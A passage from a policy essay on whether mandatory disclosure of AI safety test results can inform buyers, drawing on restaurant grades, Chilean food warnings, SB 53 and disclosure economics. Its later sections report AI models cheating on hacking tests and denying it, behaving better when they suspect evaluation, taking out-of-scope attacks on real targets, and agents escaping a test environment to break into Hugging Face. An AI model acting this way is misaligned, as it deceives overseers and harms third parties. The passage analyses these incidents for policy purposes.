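The Los Angeles cards also changed two things at once by giving customers new information and putting it at the door. Dai and Luca (2018), in *Digitizing Disclosure*, separated these effects by working with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. Posting hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. Yelp then added a prominent alert to the low-scoring restaurants' pages, which reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Because the score was already on the page, this second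 drop is good evidence that presentation itself matters, although it was measured in intentions rather than sales.

### Food warnings in Chile

Since June 2016, food companies in Chile have had to print a warning on the front of a package if the product exceeds a legal limit for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. Packages already had a nutrition table on the back, so the warnings made existing information simpler and more prominent.

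Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied the breakfast cereals that 524,000 regular Walmart customers bought between 2015 and 2018. They also asked 1,500 people in Argentina, where packages had no warning labels, how much sugar and how many calories they thought each cereal contained. When a cereal that people wrongly believed to be healthy received a warning label, demand for it fell by 40% relative to cereals without one, and the drop lasted. When people already knew a cereal was high in sugar or calories, the drop was small and temporary.

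Results for other foods fit this pattern. *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior* (Araya, Elberg and colleagues, 2020) found that the warnings reduced purchases of cereal but had no effect on cookies or chocolate, which most shoppers already know contains sugar.

A prominent safety result may likewise have little effect if it confirms what buyers already think. A "Critical" rating for hacking would surprise few people who had just read that Astra scored 100% on turning software flaws into attacks. A prompt injection rate could surprise buyers more, since they might assume that the leading models resist such attacks about equally well.

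The warnings also led many companies to change their recipes to get just below the limits, and the average concentration of sugar in cereals fell by 11.5%. Barahona and colleagues estimate that shoppers' choices alone, with prices and recipes unchanged, reduced sugar intake from cereal by 6.8%. In their model, consumers gained 70% more when companies could change prices and recipes than when they could do neither. *Food Labeling Policies*, a follow-up by the same economists that covers more kinds of food, found that consumers' sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%.

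### Why people ignore most disclosures

Most mandatory disclosures are much longer than a college rank, letter grade or food warning, which can fit in a few words. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, survey laws on loans, medical treatment, contracts and privacy, and conclude that mandatory disclosure regularly fails. In one study they cite, about 1 in 1,000 people scrolled through a website's terms before agreeing to them, and those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on more than 2,000 words. In an informal test, a software company included in its license agreement an offer of $1,000 to any user who responded. The first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

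If business customers read system cards at the same rate, a developer with 10,000 such customers would have ten readers. The true rate is probably higher, because a company about to give a model access to its data has more reason to read than someone installing a free program. But the average system card is about 15 times as long as those website terms.

Prominence does not guarantee understanding either. American lenders must disclose an annual percentage rate, which combines interest and fees in one standard figure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a finding that 90% of consumers misunderstand how it relates to the quoted interest rate. They argue that mandated disclosure needs a long series of unlikely successes by lawmakers, companies and readers. The argument for disclosing AI safety results similarly depends on five premises all being true. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar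 (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that this verdict ignores many cases where disclosure seems to work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves describe nutrition labeling as relatively successful.

Fung, Graham and Weil analyzed eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that they were often ineffective or even counterproductive, but they think lawmakers can make such policies more likely to work. In an earlier paper with Elena Fagotto, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), they argued that information changes behavior when it reaches people at the time and place of a decision, in a format that fits how they already choose. A grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions, but hospital error reports mostly did not, partly because patients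 usually relied on their doctors, families and friends.

This account explains the evidence better than a general verdict against disclosure, although its supporters' favorite example was the Los Angeles grades, whose health benefits are now in doubt. It also gives little reason to rely on system cards alone. Both sides would expect few buyers to read a 28,000-word document on a different page from the price.

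*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) adds that third parties can translate complicated disclosures for people who would never read them, as consumer groups do when they rank airlines. But it says governments should look for other policies when there is no agreed measure of the risk or when they cannot communicate it clearly. Researchers do not yet have an agreed measure for some AI risks, such as whether a model would deceive its developer.

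### Who could act on a safety result

The people who might use safety results make different decisions, so a single summary is unlikely to suit them all:

| Audience | Decision | Results most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Business buyers | Which model to trust with data and tools | Prompt injection rate; how often the model exceeds its instructions |
| Journalists | What to report on launch day | A rating with a fixed meaning; a comparison with competitors |
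| Investors | Whether lawsuits, recalls or lost customers threaten a developer's value | Serious incidents; who is responsible for managing risk |
| Insurers | Whether to cover a company that uses the model, and at what price | Failure rates in realistic use; past losses |
| Regulators | Whether to ask questions or require changes | Full results and test conditions |
| Individual users | Which app or model to use | A short warning at the moment of choice |

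In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should decide who a report is for before they write it. They think benchmark results may help researchers or customers but probably mean little to investors or policymakers. They would rather see companies explain where the real risks lie, how their strategy compares with their competitors', and who on the board is accountable. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it. The organization has drafted its own recommendations for such reports, so both have a stake in the approach. Still, a virology score does seem unlikely to help a pension fund decide whether to buy a developer's shares.

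Journalists and regulators used developers' safety disclosures in 2026. Axios drew on them to report Astra's Critical rating, and the AI Office used them before asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Specialist writers also do some of the translation that Weil and colleagues describe. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, writes analyses of individual system cards, which are often as long as a book. Campsie and colleagues regard his work as unparalleled, but also as a sign of how hard the cards have become to read.

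None of these cases shows a customer choosing a different model because of a system card. Such a choice would be hard for outsiders to observe, since companies seldom publish why they picked a supplier.

Business buyers are still the customers most likely to pay attention to published results. They have money at stake, employ people who can read a technical table, and reconsider their choice whenever a better model comes out. A large buyer can also refuse to sign a contract until the developer supplies a particular result. Most individuals lack that leverage and may use whichever model their app selects.

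Insurers could have an outsized influence, because an insurer can ask every applicant the same questions. If several insurers asked which model a company used and how often prompt injection succeeded against it, developers would have a commercial reason to publish that rate in a standard form. To set a price, an insurer would also need to know how often attackers try and how much a successful attack costs.

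### Fitting the evidence on a card

Campsie and colleagues' trading cards are easy to browse, and a reader can take in the top of one in a few seconds. But capability gets the most prominent place. On the Free Systems card for Astra, the rating "CAP99" comes directly after the model's name, followed by the labels "Reasoning", "Mathematics" and "Agentic". The three writers note that some of the most important properties are the hardest to measure, partly because models can recognize a test and change their behavior.

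Public safety indexes grade companies rather than individual models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts give each company letter grades. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. A journalist can report that in one sentence, and the grade draws on more than a single model's test results. But a buyer cannot use it to choose between two models from the same company, and it may be months old when a new model appears.

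### What a single grade hides

Anthropic's C+ was an average across six areas. One area was the companies' plans for controlling AI more capable than people, and no company scored above a D in it. The overall grade would have misled a reader who cared most about that area.

Choosing how to combine results can also determine which model wins. Suppose a regulator scores two models from 0 to 100 on three measures, with higher scores meaning safer. The first measure covers how little dangerous ability the model has with its safeguards off, the second how well it behaves, and the third how well its safeguards hold:

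| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of dangerous ability | 30 | 80 |
| Good behavior | 95 | 60 |
| Strength of safeguards | 85 | 70 |
| Average with equal weights | 70 | 70 |
| Average with half the weight on dangerous ability | 60 | 72.5 |
| Average with half the weight on behavior | 76.25 | 67.5 |

The two models tie if the regulator weights all the measures equally, but either can win if it gives one measure half the weight. Someone who worries that thieves will steal a model and remove its safeguards should prefer Model B, while a company that wants a reliable assistant should probably prefer Model A. If the regulator published only a single grade, its choice of weights would settle this disagreement without readers knowing there was one.

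Restaurant grades also combine different problems, such as rodent droppings and poor hand washing, but most customers dislike them all and do not need to know which one kept a restaurant from getting an A. However, Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that New York's inspectors differed enough to make its grades unreliable. *The Costs of Ambiguous Information Disclosure* examines how the simplified hygiene scores on Yelp can be misunderstood. For example, a customer might think 85 out of 100 is a good score in a city where most restaurants get 95.

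The objection is therefore persuasive against a single overall safety grade, but it does not rule out short summaries. Chile avoided the problem by requiring a separate warning for each nutrient. A cereal can carry a warning for sugar and none for sodium, and nobody has to decide how much sugar is as bad as a gram of sodium. AI developers could likewise report each safety result separately.

### A one-panel safety summary

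A panel of six rows could fit near the top of a launch announcement. Here is what it might have looked like for Astra, using results already published, with the legal requirements that come closest to each row:

| Entry | Result for Astra | Existing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's risk ratings | Hacking: Critical. Biological and chemical weapons: High | California: a public summary of results, but no rating scale. EU Code: Model Report |
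| Dangerous ability with safeguards off | 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, with biological filters off and refusals left out | EU Code: Model Report, with a human baseline if one exists. California: at most a summary |
| Unauthorized attacks | 60 of 499 runs when instructions did not mention the internet; 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out | EU Code: Model Report. California: a summary, if the test was part of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessment |
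| Prompt injection | Attackers succeed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts; 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol | EU Code: only if relevant to systemic risk. California: usually none |
| Signs that the model recognized a test | 41.1% to 50.6% of samples in Apollo Research's tests | EU Code: Model Report, if relevant to systemic risk. California: no specific requirement |
| Outside evaluators | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research (three days of access), Gray Swan, SecureBio | California: a public summary of the extent of their involvement. EU Code: available reports go to the AI Office |

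New York and Illinois will soon require much the same as California, but none of these laws requires a developer to include any of the six entries in a launch announcement. Space is not much of an obstacle, since OpenAI's Astra announcement included 40 rows of scores.

The panel has no overall grade, and its rows on attacks and prompt injection show how many runs or attempts the figures are based on. A column for competitors' results would make it more useful. Luca and Smith found that college applicants responded to a college's position in a ranking, and Weil and colleagues praise American fuel-economy labels for showing how a car compares with others. So far only the prompt injection row includes another model, which is also OpenAI's. For a fair comparison with competitors, developers or an outside evaluator would have to run the same tests on each model.

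Readers may also overlook an alarming result if it appears only as a row in a table. Yelp's experience suggests adding a separate alert that appears only when a model crosses a fixed threshold. For instance, a developer that rated a model Critical could be required to put that word beside the model's name wherever it advertised a capability score.

A launch announcement may not be the best place for the panel. Announcements reach journalists and enthusiasts on the first day, but a company might choose a model months later from a price list or a cloud provider's catalog. An individual might choose one from a menu in an app. If a rule applied only to announcements, many buyers would never see the panel. The full version could fit on a pricing page, but a menu has room for little more than the alert.

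Developers that sign the EU Code's safety chapter already have to compile most of this information for the AI Office, so publishing the panel would require little extra testing. The prompt injection row is the most likely to need new tests, and it is also the one that the bank in the earlier example most needed to see.

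## Whether published results can be believed

In the earlier example, a bank chose Acme's model without noticing that a competitor's model was far better at resisting prompt injection. Suppose the competitor had printed its 3% rate next to the price, and the bank had seen it. The bank would still have to decide whether to believe the figure, which is the fourth premise of the argument for mandatory disclosure. That decision involves three separate questions:

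- Did the developer publish everything the law requires, or only the results it liked?
- Is the figure accurate, in the sense that the developer ran the test it describes and got that result?
- Does the test show how the model will behave in the bank's own inbox?

Anyone can check whether a developer published what the law requires by comparing the report with the law. Checking whether the published results are accurate requires access to the developer's records or to the model. Even with both, it may be impossible to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well in use.

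### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own frontier AI framework but requires the developer to follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose. It commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI must assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier requires particular safeguards.

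In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the new document as explaining how its practices match specific legal requirements.

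This reply is more convincing for some risk categories than for others. Astra's system card rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons under the Preparedness Framework, which gives readers roughly the same information as a tier. But the Midas Project points out that the framework does not assess loss of control. The card reports several tests relevant to that risk, including the UK AI Security Institute's, but does not combine them into a rating. If OpenAI promised a tier and published none, the other results in the card probably do not make up for that.

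The Midas Project, a watchdog, made an earlier complaint in February 2026 about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. It alleged that OpenAI released the model without the safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself that the Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

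Both disputes are about how to interpret documents that OpenAI wrote. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules and only have to follow them. A successful case against OpenAI might therefore lead other developers to write vaguer frameworks.

As far as is publicly known, California's Attorney General had not brought a case under SB 53 over either complaint by early December 2026. He sued OpenAI in November, but over the break-in at Hugging Face.

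### Who checks the numbers

The Midas Project could find a missing tier by reading the system cards, but it could not have found a wrong number that way. If Acme reported that attackers succeeded in 3% of attempts and the true figure was 13%, an outsider would need Acme's test logs, or the same version of the model with the same safeguards, to discover the error.

California does not routinely check the results developers publish. SB 53 requires no audit, and developers do not have to send the state their logs. An inaccurate report is most likely to come to light if an employee reports it, an outside tester gets a very different result, or an accident leads to an investigation. Even then, the ban on false statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company would probably not pay a penalty for an honest grading mistake.

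SB 53 has no routine check because its "trust but verify" approach leaves verification to institutions that California has not yet built up. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of the law, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Qualified people are in demand both in government and at AI companies. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives the companies' confidential summaries, and Cuéllar has joined Anthropic.

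Developers are probably more likely to publish a misleading number in good faith than to fabricate one, because many employees see a frontier model's test results and SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. If the grading software counts such a cheat as a success, the developer will overstate the model's hacking ability even though it accurately reports what the software recorded.

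### California's new audit laws

In 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. They create a state-recognized auditing framework that includes independent verification organizations, according to *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. The governor's office called the standards the nation's first, CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

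State recognition could give buyers more reason to trust an auditor's opinion, since they now have little way to judge whether a testing company is competent or independent. But the new framework will help readers of transparency reports only if developers choose or are required to apply it to those reports. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028.

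The word "audit" also covers checks of very different depth:

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the report with the test logs | The logs | Wrong or missing figures | Cheating that the software graded as success |
| Grade the model's answers again | The answers and the scoring rule | Cheating and grading errors | A test that did too little to bring out the model's ability |
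| Run the test again | The same model version and safeguards | Results that depended on the developer's methods | A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test |

Comparing a report with the logs is by far the cheapest of these checks. If a law requires an audit without specifying how thorough it must be, many companies will probably choose this one. It would still help by deterring developers from leaving out unfavorable runs, but it would not have detected the cheating that the UK institute found.

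### Outside testers need the developer's permission

Independent evaluators already do some of this verification, but only on models that developers let them test. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners. According to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the company did not give the UK AI Security Institute access before release, although it gave access to similar American organizations. The institute had taken part in pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's earlier models.

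Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that frontier models would end up being reviewed only in Washington. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the institute access to new models. This would have been Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

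Mythos 5.1 still received some outside testing despite the refusals, and the institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But the refusals show that access depends on the developer's consent. This weakens outside testing as a check, because a company could stop inviting the evaluator that found the most problems. SB 53 does not require a developer to name an evaluator that it turned away.

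Even when evaluators get access and find a problem, readers seldom learn what the company did about it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and the study classified 211 of them as adverse. To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and indicate a possible credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

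Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of these (86%). A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding.

Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of serious findings counted as having no response, since the count includes any flaw a company fixed quietly without crediting the evaluator. Some companies have good reason not to describe a security fix in public. But a buyer who reads about a weakness in an evaluator's report usually cannot tell whether it is still there.

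Governments acted on these findings even less often. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some use in policy, and only one case involved binding action. The Belfer Center researchers compare this with food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They recommend similar formal procedures for AI, including guaranteed access for evaluators, a required company response, and a later check that the fix worked.

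### When a model suspects a test

An auditor with complete access could confirm every number in a system card and still not know how the model will behave in use, because a model that recognizes an alignment evaluation may behave better than usual during it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

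A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may not behave differently. The effect on a published score depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior. Suppose Acme runs 1,000 test scenarios and reports no misbehavior. If every run is a fair sample of how the model behaves in use, Acme can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below about 0.3%.

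Now suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs, and its behavior in those runs is no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Only 40 informative runs remain, and zero cases in that many runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Acme's published score is 0% in both situations, but the upper limit on the risk is more than 20 times as high in the second.

The second calculation is deliberately pessimistic. If suspicion did not change the model's behavior, all 1,000 runs would count. Readers therefore need to know how much suspicion changes behavior, but developers rarely publish that.

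Anthropic publishes how often a model's recognition that it is being tested seems to affect its behavior. For Mythos 5.2, it used an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity and a judge that scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence connected recognition of the test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior audit scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

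This 43% is compatible with the UK institute's 96%, because the institute counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted those in which recognizing a test seemed to influence what the model did. The two also used different tests. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without one a reader cannot adjust the other scores in the card.

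A developer could start by publishing separate misbehavior rates for runs with and without signs that the model recognized the test. The comparison would be imperfect, because models probably recognize tests most often in the least realistic scenarios, which may differ in other ways too. A better experiment would give the model the same tasks twice and weaken the internal signals associated with test recognition the second time. If misbehavior rose sharply, the original score would have understated it.

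Recognition does not cast equal doubt on good and bad results, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The UK institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations.

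The institute's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

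A model can therefore treat real people as simulated ones and harm them, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This makes the institute's 60 of 499 runs for Astra harder to dismiss, although Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a simulation. Good behavior in a suspected test deserves less trust, because the model may behave well only while it thinks someone is watching.

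XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because training improved them or because they recognized the evaluation. Either would lower the published rate of misbehavior, so a lower rate alone doesn't show progress.

### What SB 53 did not cover at Hugging Face

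Some dangerous behavior happens before a developer has any result to publish. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

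SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the public. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, and OpenAI had not deployed these models. The confidential summaries on internal use cover assessments of catastrophic risk, not individual break-ins.

The closest fit was the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers normally have 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents at Hugging Face took data but hurt nobody.

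A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not consider this threshold met in the case of agents that escaped a test environment. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argued that Governor Newsom should have signed his stricter original bill, SB 1047.

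The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it on July 21. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Someone who relied only on the documents that SB 53 requires might not have learned about any of these incidents.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. These would include conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, a description that closely matches the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The legislature's session ended ten days later, so there was little time to act on the request in 2026.

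One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, because a large company can absorb the costs more easily than its competitors. OpenAI has said its new safeguards cause "great cost and delays" to its research. The concern is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on how the rules are written. If the new duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53's safety duties do, the smallest competitors would be exempt.

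The amendments would fix the most obvious gap the break-in exposed. They would do little to help a reader decide whether to believe a system card, because OpenAI did not ask for audits, access for outside testers, or any change to what a transparency report contains.

### California's lawsuit

According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that violate other laws, so the state could still use SB 53 to support its case, but the suit does not depend on proving that OpenAI violated SB 53.

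The older laws have practical advantages. SB 53 did not clearly apply to the break-in, and its remedy is a fine. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones.

The case still bears on whether to believe what developers publish. California alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. If the state wins on these points, developers will have reason to check their safety claims more carefully, including those in launch announcements.

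OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, and to the safeguards it has strengthened. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

The complaint also describes how hard it was for the state to get information. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each case was, and the state says it could not get those details.

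Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups filed a separate case under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants, as well as OpenAI. If either case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask the court to order developers to hand over their internal test records, which no California agency routinely collects under SB 53.

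## Whether disclosure changes what developers test and announce

The fifth premise of the argument for mandatory disclosure is that it leads developers to test more and to give safety more prominence at launch. A disclosure requirement could also lead them to test less, because a developer that never looks for a problem has nothing bad to report, and auditors and courts can examine only the tests that a developer ran. Economists have studied both possibilities since the early 1980s, starting with an argument that no disclosure law is needed.

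### Why sellers might disclose without a law

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers will voluntarily reveal the quality of their products if buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this unraveling. Suppose five companies sell models that are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a buyer, and the differences are all due to safety. Each company knows what its own model is worth and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five values but not which model has which.

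In a simple example, five companies sell models worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and buyers know these values but not which model has which. If every company stays silent, buyers will pay the average, 60. The companies whose models are worth 100 and 80 can earn more by publishing proof, so they do. The three remaining models are worth 40 on average, so the company whose model is worth 60 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, so the company whose model is worth 40 also publishes. Buyers can then infer that the last model is worth 20, so a disclosure law would have changed nothing.

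If a company launched a frontier model without its score on one of the best-known capability benchmarks, and all its competitors reported theirs, specialists would suspect that the score was poor. That may be one reason why OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included benchmarks on which the model trailed competitors.

### Why safety results do not unravel

Unraveling depends on several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful for safety results:

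| Assumption | Problem for AI safety results |
|---|---|
| The seller knows the quality of its product, and buyers know that it does | The developer may never have run the test |
| Disclosure costs the seller nothing | A published weakness can help attackers, competitors and people suing the developer |
| Buyers can trust what the seller publishes | Outsiders can rarely check a figure, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test |
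| Buyers notice when a result is missing | Most buyers do not know which tests exist |
| Buyers care about the quality and agree on what counts as better | Much of the harm would fall on other people, and there is often no common measure |

Buyers' ignorance may be the biggest obstacle to disclosure. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopoly that sells to two groups, one aware that the product might have a harmful side effect and one that has never thought of it. The larger the unaware group, the less likely the company is to disclose, because disclosure would alert those buyers to the risk. The company discloses more if it can inform the aware group without alerting the rest.

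A system card works somewhat like that. Specialists who already worry about prompt injection can look up the rate, while someone who reads only the launch announcement may never learn that such attacks exist. The model may therefore explain why a company would publish a detailed card and a much less detailed announcement, although lack of space is another possible reason.

More competition would not necessarily increase disclosure. *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2005) found that when disclosure is costly, a monopolist can be expected to disclose more than two competing companies would. V. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao showed that a company may choose not to disclose even when disclosure is free and its product is good. In their model, buyers have different preferences, and better information can make them more sensitive to price, which starts a price war that hurts every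 seller.

These results come from theoretical models, and small changes to those models can reverse them. But companies in many industries fail to disclose. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* treats the absence of unraveling as one of the central puzzles in this research, and reviews evidence from healthcare, education and finance.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

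When sellers will not disclose voluntarily, a law can require them to, but if it covers only what they know, it gives them a reason not to find out. Matthews and Postlewaite analyzed this problem in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984), and Steven Shavell later developed the argument, including in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, written with A. Mitchell Polinsky.

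In a simple example, a product is worth 100 to buyers if it is safe and 40 if it is not. It has a 70% chance of being safe, and a test that shows for certain whether it is safe costs the seller 1. Buyers cannot see whether the seller ran the test, and they pay what they expect the product to be worth.

Suppose the law requires the seller to disclose any test result it has, and everyone obeys. Buyers then infer from silence that the seller did not test, so they pay the average value, 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. If the seller tests, it receives 100 when the product is safe and 40 when it is not, which also averages 82. But the test costs 1, which leaves the seller with 81 on average, so it is better off not testing.

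Now suppose disclosure is voluntary. If buyers assumed that a silent seller had not tested, they would pay 82 for its product. The seller could then test in secret, publish a good result and hide a bad one. It would earn 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 82 − 1 = 93.6 on average. Buyers can work this out too, so they will not go on assuming that silence is innocent. If they expect the seller to have tested, they will take silence to mean that the product is unsafe and pay only 40. The seller then has to test to have any chance of earning more:

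| Rule and buyers' belief | Seller earns without testing | Seller earns on average with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure; silence means no test | 82 | 81 |
| Voluntary disclosure; buyers think silence means no test | 82 | 93.6 |
| Voluntary disclosure; buyers think silence means a bad result | 40 | 81 |

Under voluntary disclosure, the seller tests regardless of what buyers believe and earns 81, compared with 82 under the law. A company might therefore support a disclosure law partly because the law would make not having tested look more acceptable.

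Under mandatory disclosure, the seller loses money on even a very cheap test because it gains nothing on average from the result. Under voluntary disclosure, the seller will test at any cost below 12.6, the expected gain from a 70% chance of raising its price from 82 to 100.

Enforcement can make the problem worse. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, studied a company that can hide a result but risks a fine. They found that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the company from looking for information. In the example, if buyers still pay 82 for a product with no reported result, a seller that tests and hides bad results gains 11.6 before any fines. It has a bad result to hide 30% of the time, so an expected fine of about 39 for each one would wipe out the gain. The seller therefore tests and hides bad results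 if the expected fine is lower than that, and doesn't test if it is higher.

In the example so far, the missing test does not matter, since buyers get the product either way and the test only changes the price. It does matter if an unsafe product also does 60 worth of harm to people who never bought it. If nobody tests, the product is then worth 82 − 0.3 × 60 = 64 to society on average. If the seller tests and withdraws an unsafe product, that rises to 0.7 × 100 − 1 = 69. But if the seller tests, discloses the danger and sells the product anyway, it falls to 63, because the test cost 1 and nobody acted on the result.

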